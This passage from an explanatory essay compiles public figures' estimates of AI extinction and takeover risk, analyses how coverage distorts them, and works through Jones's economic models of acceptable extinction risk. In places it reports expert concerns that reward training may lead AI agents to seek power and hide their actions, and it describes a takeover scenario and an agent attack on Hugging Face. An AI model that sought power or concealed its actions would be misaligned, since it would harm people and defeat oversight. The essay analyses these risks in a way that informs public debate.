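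The reply is correct, but it doesn't make anyone's estimate more reliable. The government's choice shows only that it is acting as if *p* were below 5 percent, which is consistent with 4 percent or one in a million. The government may not need a more precise estimate. A doctoral student who commented on Marcus's newsletter similarly argues that p(doom) matters only in relation to particular decisions, and suggests working out the thresholds for those decisions first.

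Suppose the true risk lies between the superforecasters' 0.38 percent and the safety leaders' 25 percent. Someone who accepts Bostrom's simplest calculation, with its *p\** of 97 percent, would launch at any figure in that range, while someone who accepts a risk of at most 0.1 percent would refuse at every one. The uncertainty matters only to people whose threshold falls inside the range, such as Ana (5 percent) and Carla (0.5 percent), and a survey median can't settle whether they should launch.

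Narayanan and Kapoor's advice works well for measures that impose little burden, such as outside testing of models and mandatory reporting of accidents, which are worth having whether the risk is 0.4 percent or 25 percent. It works less well for the pace of development, because no pace is good across that whole range. A long halt would be a serious mistake if the risk is negligible, and so would full speed if the risk is large.

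*p* may not be the most useful number for choosing a pace. Harford recalls the planners at a computer company who carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power but failed to consider that it might come from laptops and game consoles instead of the mainframes they sold. Even a correct p(doom) could be unhelpful in the same way, because a government that knew it would still not know how the disaster would happen or how much another year of safety research would reduce the danger.

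Narayanan and Kapoor's strongest point is that governments owe people reasons. A company that is forced to stop work deserves a better explanation than that the median researcher said 10 percent. But people who may die if the work continues also deserve a better explanation than that nobody can measure the risk.

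## How public figures' risk estimates have changed

A famous person's estimate gets far more attention than a survey median, but journalists often leave out its date. In September 2026, Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* put Dario Amodei's estimate at 10 to 25 percent, and another Axios article that week put it at 25 percent. Both articles were accurate, since he gave the first estimate in 2023 and the second in 2025.

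A person's estimate may change because they changed their mind, or because they answered a question about a different catastrophe or deadline. The table lists estimates from people's own interviews, talks and essays. A dash means they gave no deadline.

| Person | Date | Figure | Probability of what | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton | 2024 | Over 50% | Existential threat, his own impression | – |
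| Hinton | December 2024 | 10–20% | Human extinction | 30 years |
| Hinton | September 2026 | 10% "not unreasonable" | AI kills all humans | 10 years |
| Bengio | July 2023 | About 20% | A catastrophic outcome | – |
| Amodei | October 2023 | 10–25% | Something goes catastrophically wrong for civilization | – |
| Amodei | September 2025 | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | – |
| Amodei | September 2026 | None | CNN asked about extinction | 10 years |
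| Musk | March 2024 | 10–20% | AI ends humanity | – |
| Musk | February 2025 | 20% | Annihilation | – |
| Altman | September 2026 | None | "Unknown waters" | – |
| LeCun | June 2023 | None | Takeover fears "preposterously ridiculous" | – |
| Christiano | April 2023 | 22% | AI takeover | – |
| Christiano | April 2023 | 20% | Most humans die | 10 years after powerful AI |
| Christiano | September 2026 | 4% and 15% | Catastrophic loss of control | 1 year and 3 years |
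| Christiano | November 2026 | About 10% | AI takeover | 1 year |
| Christiano | November 2026 | Near 50% | AI takeover, if companies take no proactive steps | 3 years |
| Yudkowsky | March 2023 | "Most likely result" | Everyone dies, if someone builds superhuman AI under current conditions | – |
| Soares | 2026 | Over 50% | Human extinction | 10 years |
| Turner | September 2026 | About one in three | AI takeover | – |
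| Turner | October 2026 | One in three | AI kills humanity | 10 years |
| Hubinger | September 2026 | Over 10% | AI kills all humans | 10 years |

### Hinton and Bengio

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks and left Google in 2023, gave two estimates of the risk in 2024. He said he actually thought it was more than 50 percent, a remark that Yudkowsky and Soares quote on If Anyone Builds It, but that he usually gave 10 to 20 percent because other people he knew were less worried. The higher number was his own view before he took other people's opinions into account, and the lower one was his view after he did, so the table doesn't show that he became much less worried.

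On September 9, 2026, the BBC's Victoria Derbyshire asked Hinton whether the chance that AI could kill all humans within a decade was more than 10 percent. According to NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?*, he answered, "A 10% chance seems not an unreasonable estimate to me." He added that 1 percent would be "very foolish" and that nobody really knows how to make a sensible estimate. He has told CNN that anyone who gives such probabilities is "just making a wild guess".

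Ten percent is at the bottom of Hinton's usual range of 10 to 20 percent, but the period it covers had shrunk from 30 years to ten. Spread evenly, 10 to 20 percent over 30 years is 0.35 to 0.74 percent a year, while 10 percent over ten years is 1.05 percent. His implied yearly risk had therefore risen by a factor of between 1.4 and 3. This calculation may read too much into a live television answer about someone else's number. However, Hinton confirmed that his timing had changed, though he did not say why. He used to think the danger was 30 to 50 years away, then 10 to 20, and now perhaps ten or less, according to 凤凰网's *AI教父”辛顿：AI灾难越来越近，10%概率灭掉人类不是危言耸听* (2026), a Chinese account of the interview.

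Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and LeCun, put the risk at about 20 percent in 2023, when he was asking people to convince him not to worry. In 2025 he founded LawZero, a nonprofit trying to build an AI that explains and predicts without goals of its own. In January 2026 he told Fortune that this research had made him much more optimistic.

Bengio is the clearest case of someone who became more optimistic because of a new research approach. But without a second estimate from him, nobody can say how much his 20 percent figure has changed. His optimism is also about whether a safe design exists, and he could be confident of that while still expecting companies to build something else.

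### Amodei, Musk and Altman

Amodei's 2023 range covered people misusing AI and countries going to war over it, as well as runaway AI. Two years later he gave a 25 percent chance that things would go "really, really badly". That figure is within the earlier range, and the outcome is no better defined. The two statements don't show that he became more worried, and neither is an estimate of extinction risk.

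Anderson Cooper asked Amodei on CNN in September 2026 to put a probability on the risk, and Amodei did not give one. In Hindustan Times' *Could AI kill humans?*, he explains that he used to state "unconditional probabilities" because it was easy. He now thinks a figure like 10 percent sounds like a roll of the dice, when the outcome depends on what people do. He considers the risk very low if people take the right paths, but thinks it could be higher than 10 percent if they take the wrong ones. He counts going too slowly among the wrong paths because he thinks the wrong people would then control the technology.

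Yudkowsky and Soares object to a single p(doom) for much the same reason. They want several probabilities, each assuming a different response from society. But Amodei stopped giving a number at all, when he could have given one for each path. If he put the risk at 2 percent on the right path and 40 percent on the wrong one, his old figure of 25 percent would imply about a 60 percent chance of taking the wrong path, and most of his pessimism would be about politics. A reader of the CNN interview can't tell whether he believes anything like that. He did say the overall chance of things going wrong was "not all that high", according to NDTV Profit's *Can AI Kill Humans?* (2026), and few people would describe a 25 percent chance that way.

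Elon Musk, who owns the AI company xAI, said in May 2023 that AI had a small but nonzero chance of annihilating humanity. In March 2024 he said he probably agreed with Hinton that the chance was about 10 or 20 percent, and in February 2025 he told the podcaster Joe Rogan it was 20 percent. His estimate rose, unless by "small" he already meant 10 percent. He took at least one of his estimates from Hinton, so the two men's estimates are not fully independent.

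Altman has mostly described the danger without giving a probability. In 2015, before he co-founded OpenAI, he said superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In January 2023 he said the worst case was "lights out for all of us". In November 2025 OpenAI warned, also without giving a probability, that superintelligence could be catastrophic and said developers should not release it until they can reliably control it (Das, 2025, *Superintelligence can result in catastrophic risks, warns OpenAI*). In September 2026 Altman told Axios that "we are just sailing in unknown waters". These statements don't show whether he now thinks catastrophe is more likely than he did in 2015.

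### Christiano

Paul Christiano has published more estimates than most people in the table, so it is easier to check whether he changed his mind. He helped invent the training method behind modern chatbots and led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021. In April 2023, along with the two estimates in the table, he posted a 46 percent chance that humanity would somehow irreversibly mess up its future within ten years of building powerful AI, meaning AI that makes human labor obsolete.

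In a podcast that spring, he gave a 10 to 20 percent chance of an AI takeover that left many or most humans dead, according to Stiripesurse's *Viitorul nu sună prea bine*, a Romanian report. Someone could have accurately quoted him at 10 percent or at 46 percent. He also warned that he might say 50 percent one day and 33 percent the next without having learned anything new.

In September 2026 an OpenAI board member put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4 percent within one year and 15 percent within three, according to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026). His 2023 estimate of 22 percent had no deadline, so the lower figures don't necessarily mean he now thinks the risk is smaller.

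In October 2023 Christiano told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that there was about a 15 percent chance of AI by 2030 that could build a Dyson sphere, a structure that captures a star's energy. Combining that with a 22 percent chance of takeover gives about a 3 percent chance of takeover by 2030. His new estimate for nearly the same deadline was 15 percent, about five times as high. The comparison is rough because an AI might take over well before it could build a Dyson sphere. Even so, the increase is too large to put down to daily variation, and he said that his view had changed.

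In *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*, Raj quotes Christiano's reasons as "the recent trajectory of capabilities and the continued difficulty of alignment". Christiano thought AI might soon do AI research by itself, and that six months of this could bring more algorithmic progress than the previous decade. He also thought training by reward could teach AI agents to seek power and hide their actions, and that recent incidents with agents had made this more than a theory.

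Christiano's estimate rose again that autumn. On a podcast released on November 16, he gave a 10 percent chance of an AI takeover within one year and a nearly 50 percent chance within three, according to EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50% if Labs Fail* (2026). The 50 percent figure assumes that AI companies take no proactive steps, so it is not directly comparable with his three-year estimate from September, which was less than a third as high. A week before the podcast came out, he had told an audience in Toronto that the risk would be something like a coin flip if the industry built AI by the fastest possible route. He expected the real risk to be much lower because he did not think the industry would go that fast.

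The one-year estimate seems to have no such condition, and it rose from 4 to 10 percent in about two months. Among Christiano's reasons for alarm was a test made of jobs that take freelancers about ten hours. In a year, AI systems had gone from doing under 2 percent of these jobs acceptably to around 40 percent. He also thought AI had advanced mathematics more in October than in the previous decade, and in BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) he asked what would happen if the same occurred in machine learning.

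He had also raised his probability of a sustained acceleration in AI progress from one half to about two thirds. This can explain only part of the increase. If all the danger came from such an acceleration and nothing else had changed, his 4 percent would have become 5.3 percent. He may also have expected the acceleration sooner, or he may have felt more pessimistic that day.

### LeCun, Yudkowsky, Soares and Turner

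LeCun's opinion has hardly changed. In June 2023 he told the BBC that fears of an AI takeover were "preposterously ridiculous", and Axios quotes him calling doom "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". He thinks any number is a wild guess. His comparison allows for more danger than it might seem to, since someone who gives nuclear war a 10 percent chance of destroying civilization this century could give AI a 1 percent chance and still agree with him.

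Yudkowsky changed his view much more, but long before most people had heard of him. He first believed that AI would be friendly, according to the Los Angeles Times, and later came to expect that it would kill everyone. He has been close to certain for years, though not as certain as some people claim. Hinton once said Yudkowsky was 99.999 percent confident, but the website for Yudkowsky's book says this would be "an insane degree of confidence".

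Soares puts the chance of extinction within the next decade above 50 percent, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Expert Says He Stopped Saving for Retirement*. This is consistent with the title of the book he co-wrote, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, because the title doesn't say whether anyone will build superintelligence. For example, if he gave a 60 percent chance to someone building it within ten years, and a 95 percent chance to extinction if they did, the overall chance would be 57 percent. He probably believes his estimate, since he stopped paying into his retirement account about a decade ago, long before he had a book to promote.

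Alex Turner, a former research scientist at Google DeepMind, used to be known for criticizing the case for doom. In his 2024 essay *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, he argued that some well-known arguments rested on a mistaken picture of how training works. In September 2026 he wrote in The Guardian that the chance of an AI takeover was roughly one in three. On October 23 he told a summit in New Delhi that AI had a one-in-three chance of killing humanity within ten years, according to EconoTimes' *Alex Turner Puts AI’s 10-Year Risk of Killing Humanity* (2026).

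The October claim is much stronger, because people could survive a takeover and the takeover could come after 2036. If Turner meant both statements exactly, he must think that nearly every AI takeover will happen within ten years and kill everyone. He more likely answered two questions with one gut feeling, since he called the estimate intuitive. He probably became more worried after 2024, but we can't measure the change because his essay from that year gave no number. He could also still reject the arguments he criticized then and have other reasons to worry.

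Other researchers have changed their estimates more, or have given wider ranges. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, raised his estimate from about 20 percent to over 80 percent in the two years to 2023. Jan Leike, who now works at Anthropic, agreed in 2023 that his estimate was somewhere between 10 and 90 percent.

### Coxon's resignation and Hubinger's figure

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic after three years of research there and at OpenAI. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote. He said that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He expected critics to call this marketing and denied it, writing that executives expressed fear in private but chose sensible-sounding words for the press. Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* prints most of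 his statement, which contains no percentage.

Within hours, Evan Hubinger wrote that Coxon was correct and gave his own risk estimate of more than 10 percent. He worried about superintelligence arising from AI that improves itself, and Anthropic had said this self-improvement was happening faster than it expected.

Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, also backed the warning. He said extinction could happen within the next few years and that current methods can only "nudge AIs towards better behavior", according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Exec Admits ‘We Do Not Yet Have A Plan’*. Like Hubinger, he was speaking for himself. The investor Bill Ackman called the news "concerning" in a one-word reply.

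On September 9 OpenAI announced that Christiano was joining the board of the nonprofit foundation that oversees it. He warned that day of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" and said the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to make the risk acceptable. He said most people could die if that happened (Mint, *After Anthropic's Jacob Coxon, OpenAI's new safety hire Paul Christiano warns*). Hinton gave his BBC interview the same day. Coxon's post had over 110 million views by the end of the week. Many people took Hubinger's reply, which came weeks before Anthropic hoped to go public, for either a blunder or a deliberate attempt to market the company through fear.

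Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was immediately available to CNBC for comment, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *Why Did Anthropic Researcher Jacob Coxon Resign?*. When CBS News asked Britain's AI Security Institute about Coxon's claims, a government spokesperson replied that the institute worked closely with Anthropic and had just tested OpenAI's newest model.

Amodei gave the fullest response that weekend, in his essay on pacing and two television interviews. He told CNN that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". He also said that Coxon had called Anthropic the most responsible company and was criticizing the whole industry. Coxon may well have said that somewhere, but his resignation post accused Anthropic by name of gambling with people's lives. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind soon supported Amodei's call to slow down.

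According to *Anthropic'in CEO'su Amodei'den yapay zekanın gelişim hızına yönelik itiraf*, a Turkish account in Cumhuriyet, Amodei said on CBS that AI's benefits outweighed its risks and that nobody needed to panic and shut everything down. He admitted that he had never fully grasped what such fast progress would feel like.

### After September

In November, Christiano gave three public lectures in Toronto in a series named after Hinton. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, quotes his opening claim that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". By "takeover" he meant that AI systems would decide what happens on Earth, and that anyone who tried to stop them, including the president, would be as helpless as one person trying to stop the US military.

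Christiano and Wiblin (2026) argue in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* that the July attack on Hugging Face followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover would. It differed greatly from a takeover attempt in that the agents had not come to see people as obstacles and did not want to take over. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Christiano also wanted AI companies to stop work on better algorithms "right now". He was speaking for himself, not for OpenAI's board.

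Critics also repeated their objections. Antena 3's *Avertismentul unui membru din conducerea OpenAI* reports both Christiano's warning and Gary Marcus's view that AI has no credible way to wipe out humanity in the near term.

Also in November, the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts how likely AI was to cause extinction, or a comparably permanent loss of human control, before 2050. Three mathematics professors at Chalmers University of Technology estimated 60 to 80 percent. Others thought the risk was low and the evidence very weak, and some said nobody knew enough to estimate it, according to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*. Olle Häggström, who wants AI development to stop, is also a mathematics professor at Chalmers, so the three highest answers may not be independent.

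### Whether executives exaggerate or play down the risk

Critics of the AI companies accuse executives of exaggerating the danger for two reasons. A product powerful enough to end the world might impress investors, and the Los Angeles Times mentions cynics who think the biggest companies want regulation that would keep out new competitors. Coxon and Amodei, by contrast, accuse people in the industry of playing the danger down. CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026) quotes Amodei as saying, "For too long the industry lied" about the risks. A company that admits a 25 percent chance of disaster gives governments a reason to stop it.

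Coxon says that executives sounded more worried in private than in public, the reverse of what one would expect if they were exaggerating the risk. He is only one witness, and nobody can check private conversations, but a legal dispute between Musk and Altman later made one early email public. In May 2015, Altman wrote to Musk that he had been thinking about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and had concluded that this was almost certainly impossible. OpenAI did not exist yet, so it had nothing to advertise. Amodei's concern also predates his company, Anthropic, which was founded in 2021. Chivers (2026) points out in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* that Amodei and Christiano co-wrote an influential paper on AI safety in 2016.

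These examples show that the worry was probably sincere at first, but executives may not always have honest reasons for talking about it now. A sincere belief can also be good for business, and an executive can choose when to mention it.

The timing of Amodei's statements fits neither accusation very well. He stopped giving his 25 percent estimate in the weeks before the share sale, when he would probably have kept repeating it if he wanted to use fear to sell shares. He also asked for regulation in the same interviews, which he probably wouldn't have done if he wanted to avoid it. He opposes a ban, and his stated reasons may be sincere, but a ban would also put him out of business.

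Lobbying records would be better evidence than interviews. A company that wants rules mainly to hinder competitors would probably support the ones that are expensive for small firms and quietly resist those that would slow its own best models. The best evidence that a company is playing down the risk would be internal estimates much higher than its public ones. The Guardian reported on September 29 that Anthropic's documents for its share sale warned of existential risks to humanity. This warning is weak evidence, because investors can sue a company that leaves out a serious risk, so its lawyers have a reason to list everything.

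Hubinger's post seems unlikely to have been marketing, because he told potential customers and shareholders that his company had no plan for controlling what it was trying to build. Coxon had just left the company, so he is even less likely to have been promoting it.

Critics of doom predictions also have interests at stake. LeCun founded AMI Labs to develop an alternative to large language models, so he gains if people think those models are a dead end. Safety organizations have an interest too, because urgency helps them raise money. Infobae relays this point from Gizmodo, whose writer thought it would be cynical to treat such interests as the whole explanation.

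Interests can't explain most of the disagreement. Most of the Nordic researchers were not selling AI, but they disagreed about as much as the executives do. Even if we could prove that an executive had a bad motive, that would only justify ignoring their estimate, and we still wouldn't know whether it was too high or too low.

### Whether estimates have risen

In public statements, some people who were already worried about AI have raised their risk estimates. Christiano's estimate clearly went up, Musk's and Turner's probably did, and Hinton now expects the danger sooner. Amodei's two figures are consistent with no change. Bengio has become more hopeful, while the views of LeCun, Yudkowsky and Soares have stayed roughly the same since 2023.

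The estimates have not converged. Axios reports both LeCun's dismissal and a figure of 99.99 percent from Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher. Several people have settled on figures between 10 percent and one in three, but for different events. Turner's one in three is for a takeover, while Hubinger's more than 10 percent is for extinction. Two people with identical beliefs could give these estimates if they thought that about a third of takeovers would kill everyone.

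Public figures' timelines for dangerous AI have changed more clearly than their probability estimates, though not always in the same direction. In late 2025, after a disappointing release from OpenAI, Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* drew on interviews with 20 people who study or advocate AI safety. Most said they expected dangerous systems slightly later than they had a year before. Less than a year afterwards, Hinton and Christiano were talking about much shorter timelines.

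Expecting superintelligence sooner makes a decision more urgent but doesn't necessarily make catastrophe more likely. Someone who always gave superintelligence a 20 percent chance of killing everyone, and who now expects it in 2030 instead of 2050, will report a much higher risk for the next decade. Their *p* for launching it is still 20 percent, and their reason to accept or refuse the gamble is the same, but there are fewer years left to lower that risk.

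News reports make the rise look larger and more sudden than it was. Many attributed Hubinger's number to Coxon, whose resignation made him more newsworthy. The headline of Chen (2026), *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon*, also made the deadline six years earlier, although the article reports Hubinger's words correctly. The Los Angeles Times' summary changed "within the next decade" to "this decade". Even Shendruk (2026), who rightly complains in *Stop trusting the extinction math* that no data support the 10 percent, mistakenly puts the predicted extinction before 2030. If a 10 percent risk were spread evenly over the decade, the chance of extinction by the end of 2030 would be only about 4 percent. L'Express' *La probabilité que l’IA détruise l’humanité*, published in December, still attributes the number to Coxon.

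Christiano got similar treatment. He told his Toronto audience that an AI accident was the most likely cause of their deaths, while Wells's subtitle makes the stronger claim that AI "will probably kill most of us". Heart disease is the most common cause of death in the United States, but it kills only about one American in five. Similarly, AI could be the most likely cause of someone's death at a probability of only about 25 percent.

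Campaigners also choose which figures to quote. Yudkowsky and Soares's list of expert opinions includes Hinton's "more than 50 percent" but leaves out the 10 to 20 percent he usually gives. Everyone who gives a probability on the list signed the same 2023 statement on the risk of extinction, so LeCun appears only as someone who shared a prize. The list is useful for checking who said what, but an average of its numbers would reflect only the views of people who were already alarmed.

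The list shows that AI researchers were saying such things before September 2026, contrary to the impression left by the headlines. In 2011 an interviewer asked Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, how likely badly designed AI was to cause human extinction within a year of reaching roughly human level. "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%," he said. "I don't think anybody has a good estimate of this."

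## How much risk economic growth could justify

Economists have tried to work out the probability of extinction at which economic growth from AI would just be worth the risk. Several of them start from *The A.I. Dilemma*, which the Stanford economist Jones circulated in 2023 and *American Economic Review: Insights* published in 2024. Jones asks how much extinction risk a society should accept in return for an AI that makes it rich. His answer depends heavily on how much extra money benefits people who are already comfortable.

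### What a year of life is worth

Comparing deaths with economic gains requires putting a dollar value on a life. American policymakers use about $10 million, which is the value implied if someone would pay $1,000 to avoid a one-in-10,000 chance of dying. A 40-year-old might live another 40 years, so each year is worth about $250,000. The average American consumes about $40,000 worth of goods and services a year, so Jones values a year of life at about six times yearly consumption.

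### When to switch the AI off

In Jones's simpler model, an AI raises everyone's consumption by 10 percent for each year it runs, and each year carries a 1 percent chance that it kills everyone. Society chooses how many years to run it and then switches it off. Growth then stops, and if humanity survives, consumption stays at the level it has reached. To simplify the mathematics, Jones assumes that all the growth and all the danger arrive at once.

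Suppose society is considering one more year. If people survive, they gain 10 percent of their consumption in every later year. But there is a 1 percent chance that they lose all those years, each worth six times their consumption, so the expected loss is 6 percent of consumption. The gain is larger, and society should run the AI. As people get richer, though, a year of life becomes worth more relative to what they consume. Once it is worth ten times their consumption, the expected loss is also 10 percent, and it is time to stop. In general, society should run the AI until

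value of a year of life ÷ yearly consumption = growth rate ÷ yearly extinction risk

If the yearly risk is 2 percent, the right-hand side is only 5. The average American's multiple is already 6, so society should never switch the AI on.

At a 1 percent annual risk, the answer depends on how rich people must get before the multiple rises from 6 to 10. That depends on the utility function, the formula economists use for how good life is at each level of consumption. Under logarithmic utility, every doubling of consumption improves life by the same amount, whether from $20,000 to $40,000 or from $20 million to $40 million. The multiple is then 6 plus the natural logarithm of the factor by which consumption has grown, so it reaches 10 when that factor is e⁴, or about 55. At 10 percent annual growth this takes 40 years, and a 1 percent annual risk over 40 years amounts to about a one-in-three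 chance of extinction.

American income per person has grown about 18-fold since 1870, so the boom would be a much larger change in much less time. On the model's scale, life is worth 6 units today and would be worth 10 afterward. A two-thirds chance of 10 has an expected value of 6.7, which makes the gamble slightly better than leaving the AI off.

Logarithmic utility also implies that making the AI safer would make extinction more likely, because society would run it for longer. This is hard to believe. If the yearly risk were 0.5 percent, society would run the AI for 140 years under the same rule, until people were 1.2 million times as rich, and the total chance of extinction would be about 50 percent. As the yearly risk approaches zero, the total approaches 63 percent.

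### Why extra wealth stops mattering

Economists use γ to measure how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Logarithmic utility is the case where γ is 1. At γ = 2, life today is still worth 6 units, but its value follows the formula 7 − 1/*c*, where *c* is consumption as a multiple of today's. Doubling consumption raises the value to 6.5, doubling it again raises it only to 6.75, and a 55-fold increase over today's level raises it to 6.98. Economists call this function bounded because the value stays below 7 however much consumption grows. If this function is right, no amount of money can make anyone's life more than a sixth better than the average American's today.

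This ceiling lowers the acceptable risk. At γ = 2, the multiple reaches 10 when consumption has grown by 57 percent, which takes 4.5 years and carries a total risk of 4 percent. Running the AI for another 35 years would make people far richer, but it would improve their lives by only about a tenth and raise the total risk to one in three.

| γ | Yearly risk | Years of running the AI | Consumption afterwards | Total extinction risk |
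|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 1% | 4.5 | 1.57 times | 4% |
| 3 | 1% | 2.4 | 1.27 times | 2% |
| 1, 2 or 3 | 2% | 0 | Unchanged | 0% |

Jones doesn't choose a value of γ, though he notes that much of economics uses values above 1. *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, by the blogger harsimony (2024), puts the measured value at around 1.5. At that value, Jones's rule would allow about eight years and a risk of about 8 percent.

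AI might also raise the ceiling. In *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, a post that extends Jones's work, Tom Houlden relays the economist Philip Trammell's argument that infinite wealth can buy a better life today than it could a thousand years ago, because people have since invented new medicines, foods and electronics. An AI that makes people rich would presumably invent things too. If its inventions lifted the ceiling from 7 to 10, unlimited wealth could make life two thirds better instead of one sixth.

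### A single gamble

Society may not be able to run a superintelligence for 4.5 years and then switch it off. In Jones's richer model, the AI either kills everyone at launch or permanently speeds up growth. Without the AI, the economy grows by 2 percent a year rather than stagnating as in the simpler model. The break-even probability *p\** is again 1 − *W*/*A*, where *W* is the value of the future without the AI and *A* is its value after a successful launch.

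Jones adds up the utility of everyone alive in each year. He discounts later years at an effective 2 percent, half for impatience (net of births) and half because about 1 percent of people die each year. With γ at 2, *W* is 325 units for each person alive today.

| If the launch succeeds | *A* | *p\** |
|---|---|---|
| 10% growth | 342 | 4.9% |
| Infinite consumption at once | 350 | 7.1% |
| 10% growth and half the mortality | 458 | 29.0% |
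| Infinite consumption and half the mortality | 467 | 30.4% |

Infinite consumption is worth surprisingly little. A stagnant economy would give a total of 300 and the ceiling is 350, so ordinary growth achieves half of the possible improvement without any AI. In *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, an article from the Stanford research institute SIEPR, Jones says that 10 percent growth would be "just as good as a singularity", the economists' term for a moment of infinite growth, because everyone would end up as rich as Bill Gates.

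If γ is just above 1, the break-even probability is 35 percent for 10 percent growth and 93 percent for infinite consumption. If γ is exactly 1, society should accept any risk short of certain death to get infinite consumption, which Jones finds unappealing. With a γ of 1.5, his formula gives a break-even probability of about 10 percent for 10 percent growth. So two people who agree that the extinction risk is 8 percent, and agree on AI's economic effects, should vote differently if one has a γ of 1.5 and the other a γ of 2.

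### Why longer lives count differently

An AI that raised growth to 10 percent would probably also improve medicine. Jones supposes that it halves yearly mortality from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, which doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200. The extinction risk worth accepting then rises from 4.9 to 29 percent, and nearly all of that rise comes from the extra years of life. By the same formula, an AI that halved mortality without affecting growth would justify a risk of about 26 percent.

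Jones explains that longer lives and extinction are "in the same units". A launch puts years of life at risk and better medicine adds them, so one can offset the other directly. In the model, each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before, but a person's second century is just as good as their first. Someone who thinks long lives get tedious would accept less risk. Bostrom's calculation, with its *p\** of 97 percent, gives longer lives even more weight because it counts only years of life and assumes a much longer life expectancy.

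People who care more about the distant future accept less risk if the AI only brings wealth, but more if it also halves mortality. When Jones lowers the effective discount rate from 2 percent to 0.55 percent, the break-even probability for infinite consumption falls from 7.1 to 3.1 percent, since there is more future to lose and ordinary growth would make most of it rich anyway. If the AI also halves mortality, the same change raises the break-even probability from 30 to 91 percent.

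The 91 percent figure depends heavily on the chosen numbers. Mortality is part of the effective discount rate, so halving it lowers that rate from 0.55 percent to 0.05 percent. At that rate a benefit a thousand years away still counts for about 60 percent of one today, and *A* comes to 14,000 units against 1,233 for *W*. Jones also holds the birth rate constant, so lower mortality makes the population grow faster forever. To show that this doesn't matter, he offers another example in which the same number of people are born every year and nobody discounts the future. Doubling their lifespans doubles the number of people alive at any time, and a planner who adds up everyone's welfare would accept a risk of up to 50 percent. That is still enormous, but the drop from 91 percent suggests that population growth matters a good deal.

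harsimony presses this point, arguing that an AI able to double lifespans could surely raise the birth rate too. Under Jones's assumptions, one extra percentage point of yearly population growth would raise the break-even probability for infinite consumption from 7 to 54 percent, even with no change in mortality. Two extra points would raise it to 100 percent. A society that applied such a rule to one gamble after another would almost certainly destroy itself.

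harsimony tries to fix this by making additional people lose value as additional dollars do. With logarithmic value for population, the acceptable risk comes out at 36 percent, and with a more sharply curved function it is 8 percent. These figures are only illustrations, particularly as the post gives two incompatible answers for its unmodified rule at 2 percent population growth. But they show how much of the result comes from treating a larger population as a benefit, which the person-affecting view denies.

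Other extinction risks have a similar effect to impatience. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) derives a discount rate from extinction risk, because people have less reason to invest in a future they may not see. Anyone who expects extinction therefore has less incentive to prevent it. The effect is small in Jones's model. Adding a 1 percent yearly risk of extinction from other causes, which the AI does not reduce, raises the break-even probability for 10 percent growth from 4.9 to about 5.5 percent.

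### Whose risks and whose gains

Under logarithmic utility, Jones finds that society should run the AI for 40 years if the yearly risk is 1 percent, but not at all if it is 2 percent. He calls both figures "completely made up". His one-off model is more useful because it produces a threshold for acceptable risk without assuming how dangerous the AI is. It still requires guesses about growth and mortality after launch, since no such AI has been launched.

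The danger may also depend on things the model holds fixed. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, argue that developing advanced AI in a growth-oriented economy is likely to raise existential risk. They would limit resource use and favor AI tools over independent agents. Leopold Aschenbrenner and Trammell suggest nearly the opposite, that faster growth could get humanity through its most dangerous period sooner. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) disputes another premise, that a superintelligence with the wrong goals will harm people, and asks what incentives it would have to help them.

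Both of Jones's models have one planner who chooses for everyone, but people with different incomes would choose differently. They can't all get what they want, because they live in the same world. In the simpler model, with γ at 2 and a yearly extinction risk of 1 percent, everyone would want to run the AI until their own consumption reached 1.57 times today's American average. Someone at half the average would need about 11 years to get there and would accept an 11 percent risk of extinction over that time. Someone at twice the average is already past that level and would never switch the AI on.

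Jones told SIEPR that poor countries might therefore tolerate more risk than rich ones. But poor people would have little reason to accept that risk if they expected the owners of AI to keep most of the gains. He also pointed out that the entrepreneurs who design AI systems may be more willing to take risks than the average person. Most of them are rich, though, which in his model should make them more cautious unless their γ is unusually low.

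In a further simplification that Jones acknowledges, his planner treats a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10 percent of the population, because each person has a 10 percent chance of dying in both cases. Many people think extinction is worse. If 10 percent of the population died, about 7.5 billion people would be left to mourn them and rebuild, but extinction would leave nobody. Jones accepts that people who share this intuition could want a lower threshold than his.

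*A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) calls models like Jones's indispensable but argues that they leave out much of what makes a life good. A person with infinite consumption and no say in anything would score the full 7 units. If people also care about having some control over their future, a successful launch could be worth less than Jones assumes.

### Pausing before launch

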